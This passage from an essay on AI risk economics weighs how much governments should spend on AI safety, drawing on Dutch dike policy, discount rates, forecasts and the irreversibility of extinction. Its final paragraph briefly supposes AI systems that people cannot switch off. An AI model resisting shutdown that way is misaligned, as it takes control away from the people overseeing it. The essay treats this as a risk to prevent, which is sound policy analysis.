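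A country can also have good reason to act alone. Shulman and Thornley counted only American lives and still found that the benefits of their package far exceeded its costs. A commenter on the forum post *X risks are a tragedies of the commons* similarly argues that someone who does more than their share to prevent extinction still gains enormously if the effort succeeds. Climate policy suggests that free-riding doesn't eliminate spending. Lashkari puts American spending on climate mitigation and prevention at between 0.6 and 1.2 percent of GDP, although much of the benefit goes to other countries.

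### A few dangerous years

The dike formula assumes that the yearly risk continues indefinitely. The danger from AI might last only until people learn to control very capable systems, or fail to. At a discount rate of 3.5 percent, preventing a yearly loss forever is worth 28.6 times that loss, while preventing it for five years is worth 4.5 times. If the yearly risk and loss are the same, a safeguard against a five-year danger is therefore worth about a sixth as much as a permanent dike.

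However, if the same total risk arrives sooner, governments should spend faster. In Jones's spending model, with its units corrected, the best level of spending for a total extinction risk of 10 percent is about 28 percent of GDP a year if the danger comes in five years, 16 percent if it comes in ten, and 6 percent if it comes in twenty. Total spending is similar in each case, between 1.2 and 1.6 years of GDP.

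The model assumes that money works equally well however fast governments spend it. But a safety project that took 20 years, as large Dutch dike projects do, would come too late for a danger five years away. A short deadline favors measures that developers can adopt quickly, even if slower research would achieve more per dollar.

Experts may not expect the danger to be so concentrated in time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario of rapid progress, the median estimates imply a yearly chance of about 1 in 450 until 2030, 1 in 490 from 2030 to 2050, and 1 in 920 for the rest of the century. The case for very fast spending therefore depends on more alarming forecasts such as Hubinger's.

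### Losses that nobody can repair

After the 1953 flood, the rest of the Netherlands could rebuild the southwest. Nobody would be left to rebuild after human extinction, and if a tenth of humanity died, the survivors could expect little help from outside. The usual value of a statistical life may therefore be much too low for losses on this scale.

Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person's risk is the same. He notes that many people feel the two are different, and that this could justify accepting less risk. Counting one future generation, as Jones does in the spending model, triples the loss, which makes the optimal limit on the risk three times stricter under the dike formula.

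Chevalier says people may instead consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, and notes that philosophers disagree about whether it would be bad at all. Some AI catastrophes might not involve mass death. Lashkari's examples are mass unemployment and an extreme concentration of power. A value per life can't measure those losses, so an estimate based only on deaths understates what AI safety is worth.

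An extinction also leaves no chance to correct a mistake, which is a reason to spend more beforehand. Other fields have relied on learning from their mistakes. Behrens and Özcan observe that several high-risk industries adopted thorough safety rules surprisingly late, often only after an accident. If an engineer underestimates a flood risk tenfold, a flood will probably expose the error, and the damage will be terrible but limited.

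Smaller AI accidents could provide some of that experience, but databases of AI incidents mostly rely on voluntary reports, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Small accidents also may not resemble a catastrophic one. Engineers can learn a great deal about dikes from years of minor leaks, but minor errors by AI systems that people can easily switch off may be much less informative about a system that they can't.
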